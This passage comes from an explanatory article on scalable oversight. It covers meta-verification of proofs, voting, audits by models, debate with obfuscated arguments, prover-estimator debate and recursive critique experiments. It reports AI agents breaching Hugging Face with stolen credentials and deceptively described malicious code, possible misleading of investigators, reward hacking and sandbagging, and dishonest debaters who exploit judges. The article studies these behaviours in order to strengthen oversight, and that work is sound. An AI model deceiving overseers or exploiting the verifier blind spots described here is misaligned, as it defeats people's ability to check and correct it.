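2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the system collects *m* assessments from the meta-verifier. The analysis is valid if a majority of the assessments confirm it.
3. The system looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least *k* of them are valid, the proof receives that score. If no reported flaw survives anywhere, the proof receives 1. Otherwise, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

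Suppose *n* = 8, *m* = 5 and *k* = 2. Five analyses find nothing wrong, one gives 0.5 for an omitted detail, and two give 0 for a lemma they call false. If the meta-verifier confirms both analyses about the lemma, the label is 0. If it confirms only one, the proof goes to an expert or drops out of the dataset. If it rejects all three criticisms, the label is 1.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human annotation entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the labels aligned well with experts' judgements in quality checks, but they give no figure for the agreement. Even perfect agreement would cover only the labelled proofs. The system discarded those on which the models' judgements conflicted, so it may have excluded many of the difficult examples that would have been most useful for training the verifier.

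The switch to automatic labels can also reward a verifier for missing a flaw. With human scores the verifier would lose reward, but if a flaw is missing from every analysis, the label is 1 and the next verifier gets full reward for missing it too.

### What a vote can correct

The case for automatic labelling relies heavily on repetition. Imagine that each of five assessments has an 80% chance of judging correctly whether a flaw is real. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are correct is:

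10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.942

So a majority vote would be right about 94% of the time. Requiring *k* confirmed analyses helps further. If three analyses report invented flaws and all give the lowest score, there is about a 16% chance that the vote wrongly confirms at least one, but only about a 1% chance that it wrongly confirms two or more.

If the five assessments always make the same mistakes, the vote is right 80% of the time, the same as a single assessment, and adding more assessments that share those mistakes doesn't help. Voting can even lower accuracy on hard cases. If each assessment has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of five independent ones is right about 32% of the time.

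Repeated runs of one model probably share more of their errors than the word "independent" suggests. Kong and colleagues' final verifier reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it judges the proof valid every time. Before they added this rule, the verifier accepted 81.4% of valid proofs. If the errors of the eight readings were independent, the rule would have reduced this to about 19% (0.814⁸), but it fell only to 79.4%. The rule also raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%, whereas eight independent readings would have caught almost all of them.

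*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, built on DeepSeek's method, that NVIDIA entered in the 2026 IMO. Its training data included 52,016 examples of meta-verification, though the researchers dropped the reward for self-analysis. While searching for solutions, the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements, eight from each of two versions of the model, gave it full marks.

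The official graders awarded the system 30 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Both its own verifier, at the deadline, and a separate jury of models, which Moshkov and colleagues ran afterwards, put the total at roughly 32. The difference came entirely from two problems on which the graders gave one point each. The researchers attribute it to "a shared blind spot in model-based verification". The error was small, and the models judged the other four problems correctly. But the jury missed the verifier's mistake, and it took human graders to reveal it.

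*Checking the Checkers* (2026) helps explain why shared errors matter more than random ones when a verifier's output becomes a training reward. Let *r* be the reward a developer intends, 1 for a correct proof and 0 for an incorrect one. Let *a* be the share of incorrect proofs that the verifier passes and *b* the share of correct proofs that it rejects. If its errors depend only on whether the proof is correct, then:

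average reward given = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *r*

The training method compares several attempts at the same problem, so the constant *a* cancels out and the useful signal shrinks by the factor 1 − *a* − *b*. For Kong and colleagues' final verifier, *a* is 15.0% and *b* is 20.6%, which gives a factor of about 0.64. Learning would be slower but still go in the right direction. That conclusion fails if the errors depend on something other than whether the proof is correct, such as a kind of gap the verifier always misses. Training would then reward proofs with that gap every time.

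### Using people where models disagree

If models are likely to share errors, one remedy is to use different models and send their disagreements to people. *Double Triangle Annotation* does this for French medical directories from 1887 to 1906, which list doctors' names, addresses and consulting hours. Two models from different companies transcribe each page. The system accepts each field where the transcriptions match, and a person decides the others after looking at the page and both readings. People may also be less inclined to confirm a plausible reading when they see a conflicting one beside it.

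A second pair of models and another person repeat the process, and a final reviewer settles any differences between the two results. The reasoning is that if one model is wrong at rate ε₁ and the other at rate ε₂, and their errors are independent, both are wrong at a rate of ε₁ × ε₂. For one pair this gives 0.087 × 0.044, or about 0.004. This somewhat understates the error rate for fields, because the figures are for single words and a field can contain several. But two models that are both wrong will often give different answers, which the system would detect.

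A controlled test covered one page with about 380 fields. The two people corrected 70 and 100 fields, the final reviewer corrected 16, and the final word error rate was 0.003. Two errors remained, and both began with misreadings that models shared. The surname "Taibout" was split across two lines with a hyphen. Both models in the first pair read it as "Taitbout", so nobody checked it. In the second pair, one model read "Taitbout" and the other "Taihout", and the person chose "Taitbout". The two results now matched, so the final reviewer never saw the mistake. The other error was a missing accent in "Douvillé", where the accent was faint. The final reviewer did see that name but didn't notice the error.

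The larger dataset contains 13,595 fields, and the models agreed on more than 85% of them. People checked 60 of the accepted fields and found no errors. The view calls for this kind of audit, but 60 is a small sample. If almost 5% of the accepted fields were wrong, which is more than 500 fields, a random sample of 60 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty. An auditor who wanted a 95% chance of finding at least one error when 1% of the fields were wrong would need to check about 300.

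Accuracy may also be lower elsewhere, because the project kept only 60 of 210 columns of text, dropping those on which the models often disagreed or the layout was unusually complex. In the controlled test, one of the two people who had settled disagreements also did the final review, so the last check was less independent than intended. Still, the two layers caught mistakes by people as well as by models, including an entire entry that one annotator had accidentally left blank.

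### Giving the checker one premise

Peer review offers a more direct test, because a reviewer's comment is already a critique. In *PremiseCheck*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) look for comments that misstate what a paper contains. One reviewer complained that a method had been tested only on Gopher, a model outsiders could not use, but the paper pointed to an appendix with results from a publicly available model.

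In their system, a language model first rewrites a comment as up to six explicit premises without reading the paper. A much cheaper "decision model", which returns a probability instead of text, then checks each premise against the paper. The comment receives the score of its weakest premise. If the system flags a comment, a person sees the premise that appears to be false and can check it without rereading the paper.

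Song and colleagues tested the system on 9,267 comments about 217 papers. They measured how often a randomly chosen comment with a factual error received a lower score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Field | GPT-5.5 reading the whole paper | PremiseCheck | PremiseCheck's relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 63.2% | 63.0% | 51% |
| Machine learning | 66.9% | 68.7% | 47% |
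| Natural sciences | 67.8% | 67.5% | 47% |

The cheaper system was about as accurate as GPT-5.5, but neither was very accurate. Only 4.8% of the comments on language-processing papers contained a factual error. Errors were two to three times as common among the 5% of comments that PremiseCheck ranked most suspicious as in a random selection, so only about one flag in seven to ten was correct. The method can still be worthwhile because a person can dismiss a false flag quickly. When the system checked all of a review's comments together, someone reading the three most suspicious comments per paper would have found an error in 40% of the papers that had one, compared with 29% for GPT-5.5.

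Breaking a comment into premises can introduce mistakes. In a sample of false alarms on language-processing papers, annotators traced 58% to the rewriting step, where a premise added to, redirected or blurred what the reviewer had written. A person who sees only the premise might correctly find it false and then blame the reviewer for a claim the reviewer never made. Showing the original comment as well would be safer.

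Taking the weakest premise also has a drawback. If a comment has six true premises and the decision model wrongly rejects each 5% of the time, independently, about 26% of such comments will have at least one premise rejected. The rule also suits only factual errors. PremiseCheck does worse than GPT-5.5 on comments that are faulty because they raise an unimportant concern or make an unreasonable request, so it helps a person decide whether a flaw is real but not whether it is serious.

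### Auditing a delegated investigation

Proofs and directory entries are short enough for an auditor to read in full, but the material in an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rarely was. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the researchers gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed further agents of their own.

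The researchers tried to check the results by hand, but short extracts made little sense without the surrounding text. The analysis agents also wrote well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings, so the researchers had to rely on the agents more than they wanted. One agent left a lot of data out of an early chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers took some time to notice such mistakes and expect that others remain.

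Asking another model for a second opinion did not reliably help. One transcript showed an agent using stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because other agents in the attack had approved the submission. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators on purpose, though they saw no specific case of this.

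Checks against separate records were more informative. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the researchers estimated the times and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. To find out whether important transcripts were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that had sent it. They estimated from this sample that their collection covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. These checks worked because each had a definite answer that did not depend on an analysis agent's interpretation.

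METR concluded that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes, but that nobody could have done the investigation by hand in the time available. METR could therefore either accept a reading that was imperfectly checked or leave almost all of the material unread.

How much error an auditor can accept depends on what the audit is for. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested models on transcripts that people had already labelled. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the best models caught nearly all cases of reward hacking (cheating on a test) and about 80% of sandbagging (hiding an ability). If 20 of 1,300 transcripts contained sandbagging, a model with those rates would flag 16 of them correctly and 64 others wrongly. Trying to catch the remaining four would produce more false alarms. Hall and Thompson therefore consider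 current models extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but unsuitable where people need to catch nearly every case.

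## The view that sound checks of the parts may not verify the whole

In both recursive critique and meta-verification, people answer small questions, such as whether one step follows or whether one reported flaw is real. Even if people answer these questions well, a sceptic may doubt that the answers add up to a sound verdict on a long piece of work. The best evidence for this doubt comes from researchers who were trying to make debate work.

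### A tactic that survived every change of rules

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reports on tests of the original debate proposal with human debaters and judges. Two people argued for different answers to a physics question, and a third picked the winner. To qualify, a judge had to answer five reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The judges could therefore follow an argument but probably not solve the problem themselves.

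Dishonest debaters had many ways to win, and the researchers kept changing the rules to stop them. A debater could dodge questions, so each side had to set out explicit claims and objections. A debater could also use an ambiguous word and later pick whichever meaning was convenient. With models, the remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement and later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't tailor its answer to it. With people, a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

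The researchers had no fix for one tactic, called an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater gives a long, plausible argument with a fatal mistake in it, and neither debater knows where the mistake is. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, described the resulting stalemate in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The honest debater says there must be a flaw somewhere, and the dishonest one replies that an opponent who knew of a flaw could point it out.

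As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. But they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Their work is good evidence that the tactic exists, but much weaker evidence of how often it would defeat a strong critic.

### How a critic can know that a flaw exists but not where

The clearest example comes from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a very large number that nobody is known to have factored. A fast test shows that it is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Suppose a liar says that the number *is* prime and supports this with two claims, that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and that it has none above *X*. The critic knows that at least one claim is false. But a critic who could always tell which one could keep narrowing the range until only a factor was left,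 which would solve a problem that the best computers cannot.

In the 1,024-step calculation, the critic knew where the error was and could narrow the dispute to it in ten halvings. Here the critic has to guess which half contains the error each time.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool anyone, because the honest side could explain to the judge that testing for primality is much easier than factoring. They worry more about dishonest arguments that look like honest ones, and they describe how to make one. The liar picks a claim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The liar then asserts the claim and argues that the answer follows from it.

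Imagine a liar who says that a bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry. The critic has seen the bridge fail a load test, so the critic knows that this is false, but knows nothing about the steel. The liar makes two claims:

- The girders are made of high-grade steel.
- If the girders are made of high-grade steel, the bridge can carry the lorry.

If the steel is high-grade, the second claim is false. If it isn't, the first is false and the second is true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its first part is false. So exactly one of the two claims is wrong, but the critic can't tell which from the load test.

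The liar can then defend each claim in the same way, using another fact that the critic doesn't know. This gives four claims, of which exactly one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. If each new fact is as likely to be true as not, the false claim is equally likely to be any of them. A judge who checked 100 claims at random would have slightly less than a 10% chance of finding it.

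Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every part, so these features don't set them apart from dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments, and each already had around 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

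Experts face a related difficulty when they explain themselves to outsiders. A physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may recognise the right approach, and be justified in trusting that judgement, but be unable to break it into steps a layperson could check. An honest debater in this position has to construct a new argument for the judge, and their experience may be little help in finding flaws in it or in the liar's argument.

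Critiques of critiques don't remove the problem, because the first critic says only that something is wrong somewhere, which gives a second critic nothing specific to confirm or reject. DeepSeek's automatic labelling rule gives a proof full marks if no reported flaw survives, so an obfuscated proof would pass. Iterated amplification has a similar weakness, since someone can split a question into subquestions that the model doesn't know how to answer. Irving told 80,000 Hours that any scalable oversight method could run into the problem once models are too capable for people to supervise reliably.

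### A thousand steps that are each 99.9% likely

A short calculation shows why confidence in each step can mislead. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and needs all of them. Each step is 99.9% likely to be true, and the steps are independent. The chance that all of them are true is:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368

So the argument has only about a 37% chance of being sound, even though a checker would be right to accept any single step. For the whole argument to have a 95% chance of being sound, each step would need about a 99.995% chance of being true, which allows roughly one false step in 19,500.

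The steps of a real argument are rarely independent. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, each 99.9% likely to be true. If the steps are either all true or all false, the whole argument is 99.9% likely to be sound. But if exactly one step is false, and it's equally likely to be any of them, the argument has no chance of being sound. The bridge recipe produces arguments of this second kind. Separate confidence figures for each step can't distinguish between the two cases, even if every figure is correct.

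Barnes and Christiano dealt with part of this by letting debaters make their estimates conditional. A critic who knows that exactly one of two claims is wrong can give the first a 50% chance of being true and the second a 0% chance if the first is true. This makes the critic's position coherent, but the judge still has to decide whether to believe it without a particular step to examine.

They concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find any flaw in it. This standard admits arguments short enough to search and robust ones that fail only if many of their steps are wrong, but it excludes many of the arguments for which debate seemed most promising.

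The original complexity result, which covered every problem in PSPACE, assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano extended it to the larger class NEXP by adding the cross-examination of copies. If debaters can run only for polynomial time, they expect that the judge can trust conclusions only for problems in the much more limited class MA. These problems have proofs of manageable length that a fast judge can check with the help of random choices.

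### Early attempts to divide the work

The non-profit Ought (2018) studied whether a group could answer a difficult question if each person handled a small piece without knowing the wider context. It called this idea factored cognition. Participants used a web app called Mosaic to split questions into subquestions, then split those further.

In a project called Relay, Ought (2018) looked at how people would divide up work without a required question-and-answer structure. Programmers worked on a mathematical problem one after another, each picking up where the last had left off. In one problem about prime numbers, an obvious intermediate step was to write a fast primality test. Someone could do this in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem, which made it ideal to hand over. Relay could not establish how many hard problems contain enough pieces like that.

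Ought then moved from dividing up the work to dividing up its evaluation, which is closer to what a checker does. In an experiment from January 2020, researchers wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. The method exposed some false claims because their arguments contained implausible steps. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. It expected larger trees of questions, more kinds of evidence and different instructions to help.

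Supporters of factored cognition never expected a handful of people to match an expert, so these results count less against it than they may seem to. They had in mind far larger trees of questions, with models doing most of the steps. Still, a large tree is hard to rely on when checkers disagree about single steps.

Errors built up in the same way in early experiments with models. EleutherAI, a research group, gave nested arithmetic problems to GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The model either answered directly or worked through each problem in steps.

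| Levels of nesting | Correct when answering directly | Correct when working in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 66% |
| 2 | 4% | 39% |
| 3 | 2% | 17% |

Dividing the work helped greatly at every level, but accuracy fell quickly as the problems grew because every step had to be right. Current models are far better at arithmetic, so they can go deeper before errors make their answers wrong.

OpenAI tried recursive division on a task with no such clear answers in a 2021 book-summarising project led by Jeff Wu. *AGISF Week 4*, a set of course notes from 2023, describes how a model summarised short pieces of a book, then summarised the summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. The notes warn that this may fail to capture the high-level plot. For example, chapter 2 of a detective novel might mention in passing that the gardener is left-handed, and chapter 30 might depend on that detail.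 A good summary of chapter 2 would leave it out, so it would be lost before anyone reached the chapter that explained its importance.

A checker who judged the book summary from the chapter summaries alone would also be unable to tell that the gardener had been left out. Each summary could be accurate and the final one could still miss the point of the novel.

*AGISF Week 4* gives an example for each side of the wider argument. Nobody could have reached the Moon alone, but many people did it by dividing the work. But in 1999 Garry Kasparov beat "The World", a large group of amateurs coordinated by strong players, at chess. That game tested whether a group could find good moves, which is harder than checking them. According to the notes, division may still help people verify work even if a divided group can't equal the best individual.

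### When the error lies between the claims

Fact-checkers often split a passage into separate claims and look each one up. Suppose an article says, "The hospital replaced its surgical team in May. Deaths after surgery doubled in June." Both sentences are true, but together they suggest that the new surgeons were to blame. That suggestion is false, because the hospital also began taking much sicker patients in June. A fact-checker who looked up each sentence would pass the article, since neither one states the suggestion.

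Splitting can also change what a claim means. If the second sentence had been "They doubled in June", someone would have to decide what "they" referred to before checking the claim. A wrong choice would produce a claim the writer never made. Many of PremiseCheck's false alarms arose in a similar way, when it rewrote reviewers' comments as separate premises, so the splitting needs checking too.

Barnes and Christiano had the hospital problem in their debates too. A dishonest debater could make several claims that were each correct but misleading together, and the honest debater, who had to choose one to dispute, had no false claim to choose. Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round, asking which answer was better given all of the claims. The honest debater could then dispute whether the claims together supported the dishonest debater's answer. The same remedy would work for fact-checking,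 but whoever answers the question has to consider all of the claims together, which is as hard as the original task if the document is long enough.

### Writing out the whole argument

The most direct reply to obfuscated arguments is to make the debater write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge, as in the doubly-efficient debate that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2023. An honest critic can then work through the whole argument and show the judge the step that fails. The liar in the bridge example would have to commit in writing to every fact about the steel, and the critic could check each one.

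Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) write in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that an honest debater with limited computing power can always win under the earlier protocol. But in a dispute over a large change to a program, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The original form of debate avoided this by expanding only the part in dispute.

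Length hardly matters for an argument of 1,000 steps, since a model can easily write and read that much. It becomes a problem when a model can reach an answer quickly with its own concepts but the version a person could follow is astronomically long. Barnes and Christiano had already seen this limit. When a reader suggested that both sides write out detailed arguments at the start, the reply was that this works only if the arguments are short enough to write down.

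### Letting the critic be unsure

Prover-estimator debate, the newer reply, keeps the shortcut and changes the critic's job. The critic no longer has to locate the flaw, only to give reasonable odds on where it might be. One model, the prover, gives an answer and splits the argument for it into a few subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns probabilities. A round works like this:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's current figure for a claim is too high, too low or about right.
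2. The prover lists subclaims that would settle the claim.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The rules calculate what those probabilities imply for the claim and pay the prover according to how far this is from the earlier figure.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim to take into the next round.

In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the estimator's new figures. Whatever one side wins in these rounds, the other loses.

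Suppose the estimator first gives a claim a 90% chance of being true, but its figures for the subclaims imply only 60%. Before the weighting that makes later rounds count for more, the prover gains 0.3 on average if it had said that 90% was too high, and loses 0.3 if it had said too low. The prover can therefore gain only by knowing in which direction the estimator is wrong.

This removes the advantage of obfuscation. Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator can predict that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Together, these estimates imply that the main claim is false. To gain, the prover has to find a subclaim for which 90% is badly wrong. It will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If it obfuscates again in the next round, the error is at most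 0.01.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to code review. Finding a bug by reading code is hard, but a reviewer can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests. If the programmer can't supply convincing tests, the reviewer may reject the code without having found a bug.

### What the result proves

A reviewer who can reject work without finding a flaw might reject good work too. The proof that an honest prover can win therefore assumes that the prover can answer every question that comes up as the argument is divided. It also assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

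The exact definition of robustness uses a number, ρ. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion can change with probability at most ρ × ε, so a lower ρ means a more robust argument.

Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. At least 10 of the 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If exactly 10 are wrong, chosen at random, each of the 40 has a 25% chance of being wrong but the majority is always removed, so ρ is 4. With 400 favourable studies out of 600, ρ would still be 4.

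In a proof, by contrast, if a conclusion needs two subclaims and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion can have a 2% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 2. The doubt doubles at each level, even though 2 is lower than 4. Splitting a chain of 1,024 necessary steps in half ten times therefore multiplies the doubt by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows in the same way, so for this chain the protocol does no better than a critic who picks a half at random each time. The protocol saves work only where ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims at each split. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving mathematical claims to Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and keeping this kind of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

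Let *d* be the number of levels. The main theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness:** if both assumptions hold, an honest prover can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), however the estimator plays.
- **Soundness:** for any prover, there is an estimator that limits its average payoff to *p*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η. Here *p* is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly, and η is an allowance for error.

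With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, an honest prover can expect at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. A prover that is right 80% of the time gets at most about 0.0031 + η. η has to be below 0.0008 to separate the two, and halving η quadruples the theorem's bound on the size of the estimator.

Soundness doesn't require stability. A prover with an honest but unstable argument may lose even though it is right, but instability doesn't help a false argument win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose this design because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. This makes the protocol safer but less useful, and the loss of usefulness could be large in fields where most good arguments are long chains.

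### From the theorem to a human judge

The theorem shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not how to get one. The proof constructs it by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody would have for the questions that matter. The resulting estimator is not much larger than the prover, so training could in principle find something like it, but this doesn't show that it would.

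The size is also modest only if each claim has few subclaims, because the estimator has to consider every combination of them. Going from two subclaims to ten, with everything else unchanged, multiplies the theorem's bound on the estimator's size by about 84 million. A much smaller trained model might be enough, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

A second theorem covers the outcome of successful training. Suppose the estimator responds as well as it can to the prover's strategy, and the prover chose that strategy with this response in mind. The prover then answers correctly with a probability of more than 1 − 5ε, or 95% if ε is 0.01. But with ρ = 4 and *d* = 3 again, each of the two assumptions may fail on no more than one question in 25,600.

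These guarantees concern averages. They give the prover a reason to be right across many questions, but a checker can't rely on them to show that a particular verdict is correct, which is a serious limitation for someone approving a single proof or program.

The mathematical analysis assumes that the judge never makes a mistake, as the original analysis of debate did. With a real judge, a prover could learn to steer debates towards questions that people regularly get wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that systematic human error still needs work, as does the possibility that debaters could hide information in their subclaims. They also leave to later research how to use the protocol in experiments with language models. Assuming that the prover can answer every subquestion is demanding too, since it excludes experts who are justified in trusting a conclusion but can't explain it in steps.

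The first version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the researchers found the mistake and fixed it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

Irving helped devise both replies but does not consider the problem solved. "We don't have a good solution," Irving told 80,000 Hours, adding that none of the oversight methods now in use definitely works at scale. Nobody can yet prove that one would work even in a simplified mathematical model of a superintelligent system.

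At the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. They began by taking turns to state beliefs that the other might reject, and raised a hand to show how strongly they disagreed (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky went first, saying that superalignment (aligning AI systems far more capable than people) is "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

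In the interview, Irving argues for continuing because researchers can study these failures before they become dangerous. They can write a simplified model of a superintelligent system, find which protocols fail in it and why, and then test the protocols that don't fail in small experiments. AI can speed up the theoretical part because a computer can check a proof. Resolution, the organisation Irving co-founded, is pursuing this alongside several other approaches and doesn't expect all of them to succeed.

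Irving doesn't think success with today's models is much evidence of success with superintelligent ones. Today's models can keep up an adversarial exchange for only a few turns before their accuracy falls, whereas people can debate for hours. A superintelligent model would presumably not have that weakness, so current experiments may miss the problems that matter. A debater trained against a fixed human judge could also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, just as a Go program that trains only against one weak opponent learns to exploit that opponent's mistakes and then loses badly to a strong player.

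The two therefore disagree more about what people can achieve than about what they have achieved so far. Yudkowsky's opening claim was about institutions, and proving that some protocol works would not refute it, because AI companies would still have to use the protocol. Irving thinks the methods that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't, which would make them hard to adopt while companies are racing each other. Irving argues that even a little pressure from governments to coordinate could be enough to get companies to adopt them.

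## Is judging a critique easier than finding the flaw, and does it stay easier?

Recursive critique works only if judging a critique is easier than finding the flaw, and judging a critique of a critique is easier still. Several experiments support the first assumption. The evidence for the second comes mostly from one set of experiments by Wen and colleagues, and their results are weakest at the third level and when models write the critiques.

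### Planted flaws in 2022

Saunders and colleagues gave labellers a question about a passage, along with a summary that answered it, and asked them to write as many different critiques of the summary as they could. Some labellers also saw up to eight critiques by a model, with those it rated most helpful at the top. These labellers could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it.

The summaries came from a model, from a labeller doing an honest job, and from the same labeller trying to hide a flaw. Labellers worked on each kind of summary with and without help, which made six conditions. Each question went to six labellers, one per condition.

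The researchers could tell whether a labeller with a list of suggestions had found a real flaw or accepted a bad suggestion only because the people who wrote the misleading summaries knew which flaws they had planted. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. These writers also judged whether each critique was valid, and approved 71% of those written with help and 73% of those written without it.

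The share of critiques that were valid therefore hardly changed, while the number of valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. These figures imply that the number of invalid critiques also rose, from about 0.2 to about 0.4 per summary, so whoever checks the critiques has more work.

The 45% figure depends on whether the model's critiques mentioned the flaw and whether the labeller recognised it, so it doesn't measure how well people judge a critique once they have one. Labellers edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted, and the largest increase was in minor flaws. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike, one of the researchers, called the result surprisingly strong but suggested that the labellers may not have been very careful. If so, careful experts would gain less from the same help.

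### Five tests with people

Wen and colleagues tested the next step, from judging answers to judging critiques. They recruited 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full-time as annotators, and used 64 multiple-choice questions for each of five tasks. One task was English reading from a university exam, and two were mathematics and Chinese reading from China's university entrance exam. The other two came from China's civil service exam, one on patterns in figures and one on logic, language and quantities.

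The annotators took turns at answering and at each level of critique. They had to explain their reasoning without consulting outside references. The guidelines gave examples of poor work, including a second-order critique that only said both critics were right.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The two votes took about as much total effort as one second-order critique (C²). The tally counts the two answers and two critiques that the C² reader saw.

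| Task | Answer | Critique | C² | Vote of five answers | Vote of three critiques | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 56.3 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 81.3 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 77.3 |
| Figures | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 72.7 |
| Civil service | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 82.8 |

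Accuracy rose at both steps on every task. The average gain was 11.4 percentage points from answer to critique and 4.6 points from critique to C².

People also usually worked faster at the higher levels, even though they had more to read. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Task | Minutes: answer, critique, C² | Confidence: answer, critique, C² |
|---|---|---|
| English reading | 18.4, 17.0, 15.8 | 3.07, 3.25, 3.52 |
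| Mathematics | 14.6, 14.6, 15.5 | 3.20, 3.86, 3.98 |
| Chinese reading | 17.8, 13.9, 10.3 | 3.82, 4.03, 4.08 |
| Figures | 16.7, 16.0, 15.0 | 3.89, 4.21, 4.31 |
| Civil service | 16.3, 15.5, 12.6 | 3.83, 4.03, 4.03 |

We would expect higher accuracy in less time if the work gets easier. But people who went along with two critics because they agreed would also be quick and confident. The averages combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show whether people also became more confident when they were wrong.

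Practice may explain some of the improvement. Annotators could not write a second-order critique of a question until others had written the critiques, so they probably did more of the higher-level work later. By then they had more experience, and the researchers were holding feedback sessions to improve the procedure and guidelines.

### What a vote achieves with the same effort

The tally is an easy baseline to beat. For a first-order critic, it includes only the two answers, with a random choice if they differ. If each answer is right with probability *p*, independently, the tally is right with probability:

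*p*² + ½ × 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*

A tally of two answers does no better than a single answer. In mathematics, for example, the tally scored 66.4%, and single answers averaged 66.3%. A critic who beats the tally has shown only that reading the answers is better than choosing between them at random. At the next level, the tally gives the answers as much weight as the critiques, which are more accurate.

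The equal-effort votes are a tougher test. With 64 questions, one question is worth about 1.6 points. In mathematics, C² beat the better of the two votes by 4.0 points, or between two and three questions. On the other four tasks it led by one question or less, and in Chinese reading it had no lead. On those four tasks, a team could have skipped the second level, asked for a third critique, and taken a vote with almost the same result.

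C² does slightly better on recorded time. In Chinese reading, two answers, two critiques and one second-order critique took about 74 minutes in total and gave the same accuracy as two answers and three critiques, which took 77.

### A third level

Wen and colleagues had people write third-order critiques (C³) on two of the tasks. The votes in this table took the same total effort as one C³, and the tally included all six earlier answers and critiques.

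| Task | C² | C³ | Vote of seven answers | Vote of five critiques | Vote of three C² | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 60.9 | 67.2 | 57.0 | 63.3 | 63.0 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics | 90.6 | 93.8 | 85.9 | 88.3 | 91.2 | 87.5 |

Readers were again a little faster and more confident, but from C² to C³ the number of correct answers rose only from 39 to 43 out of 64 in English and from 58 to 60 in mathematics.

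Suppose four English questions went from wrong to right and none went the other way. If each change were equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, all four would be improvements one time in 16. The two mathematics questions would both improve one time in four. All six would improve only one time in 64, so six improvements would be reasonable evidence of a real gain.

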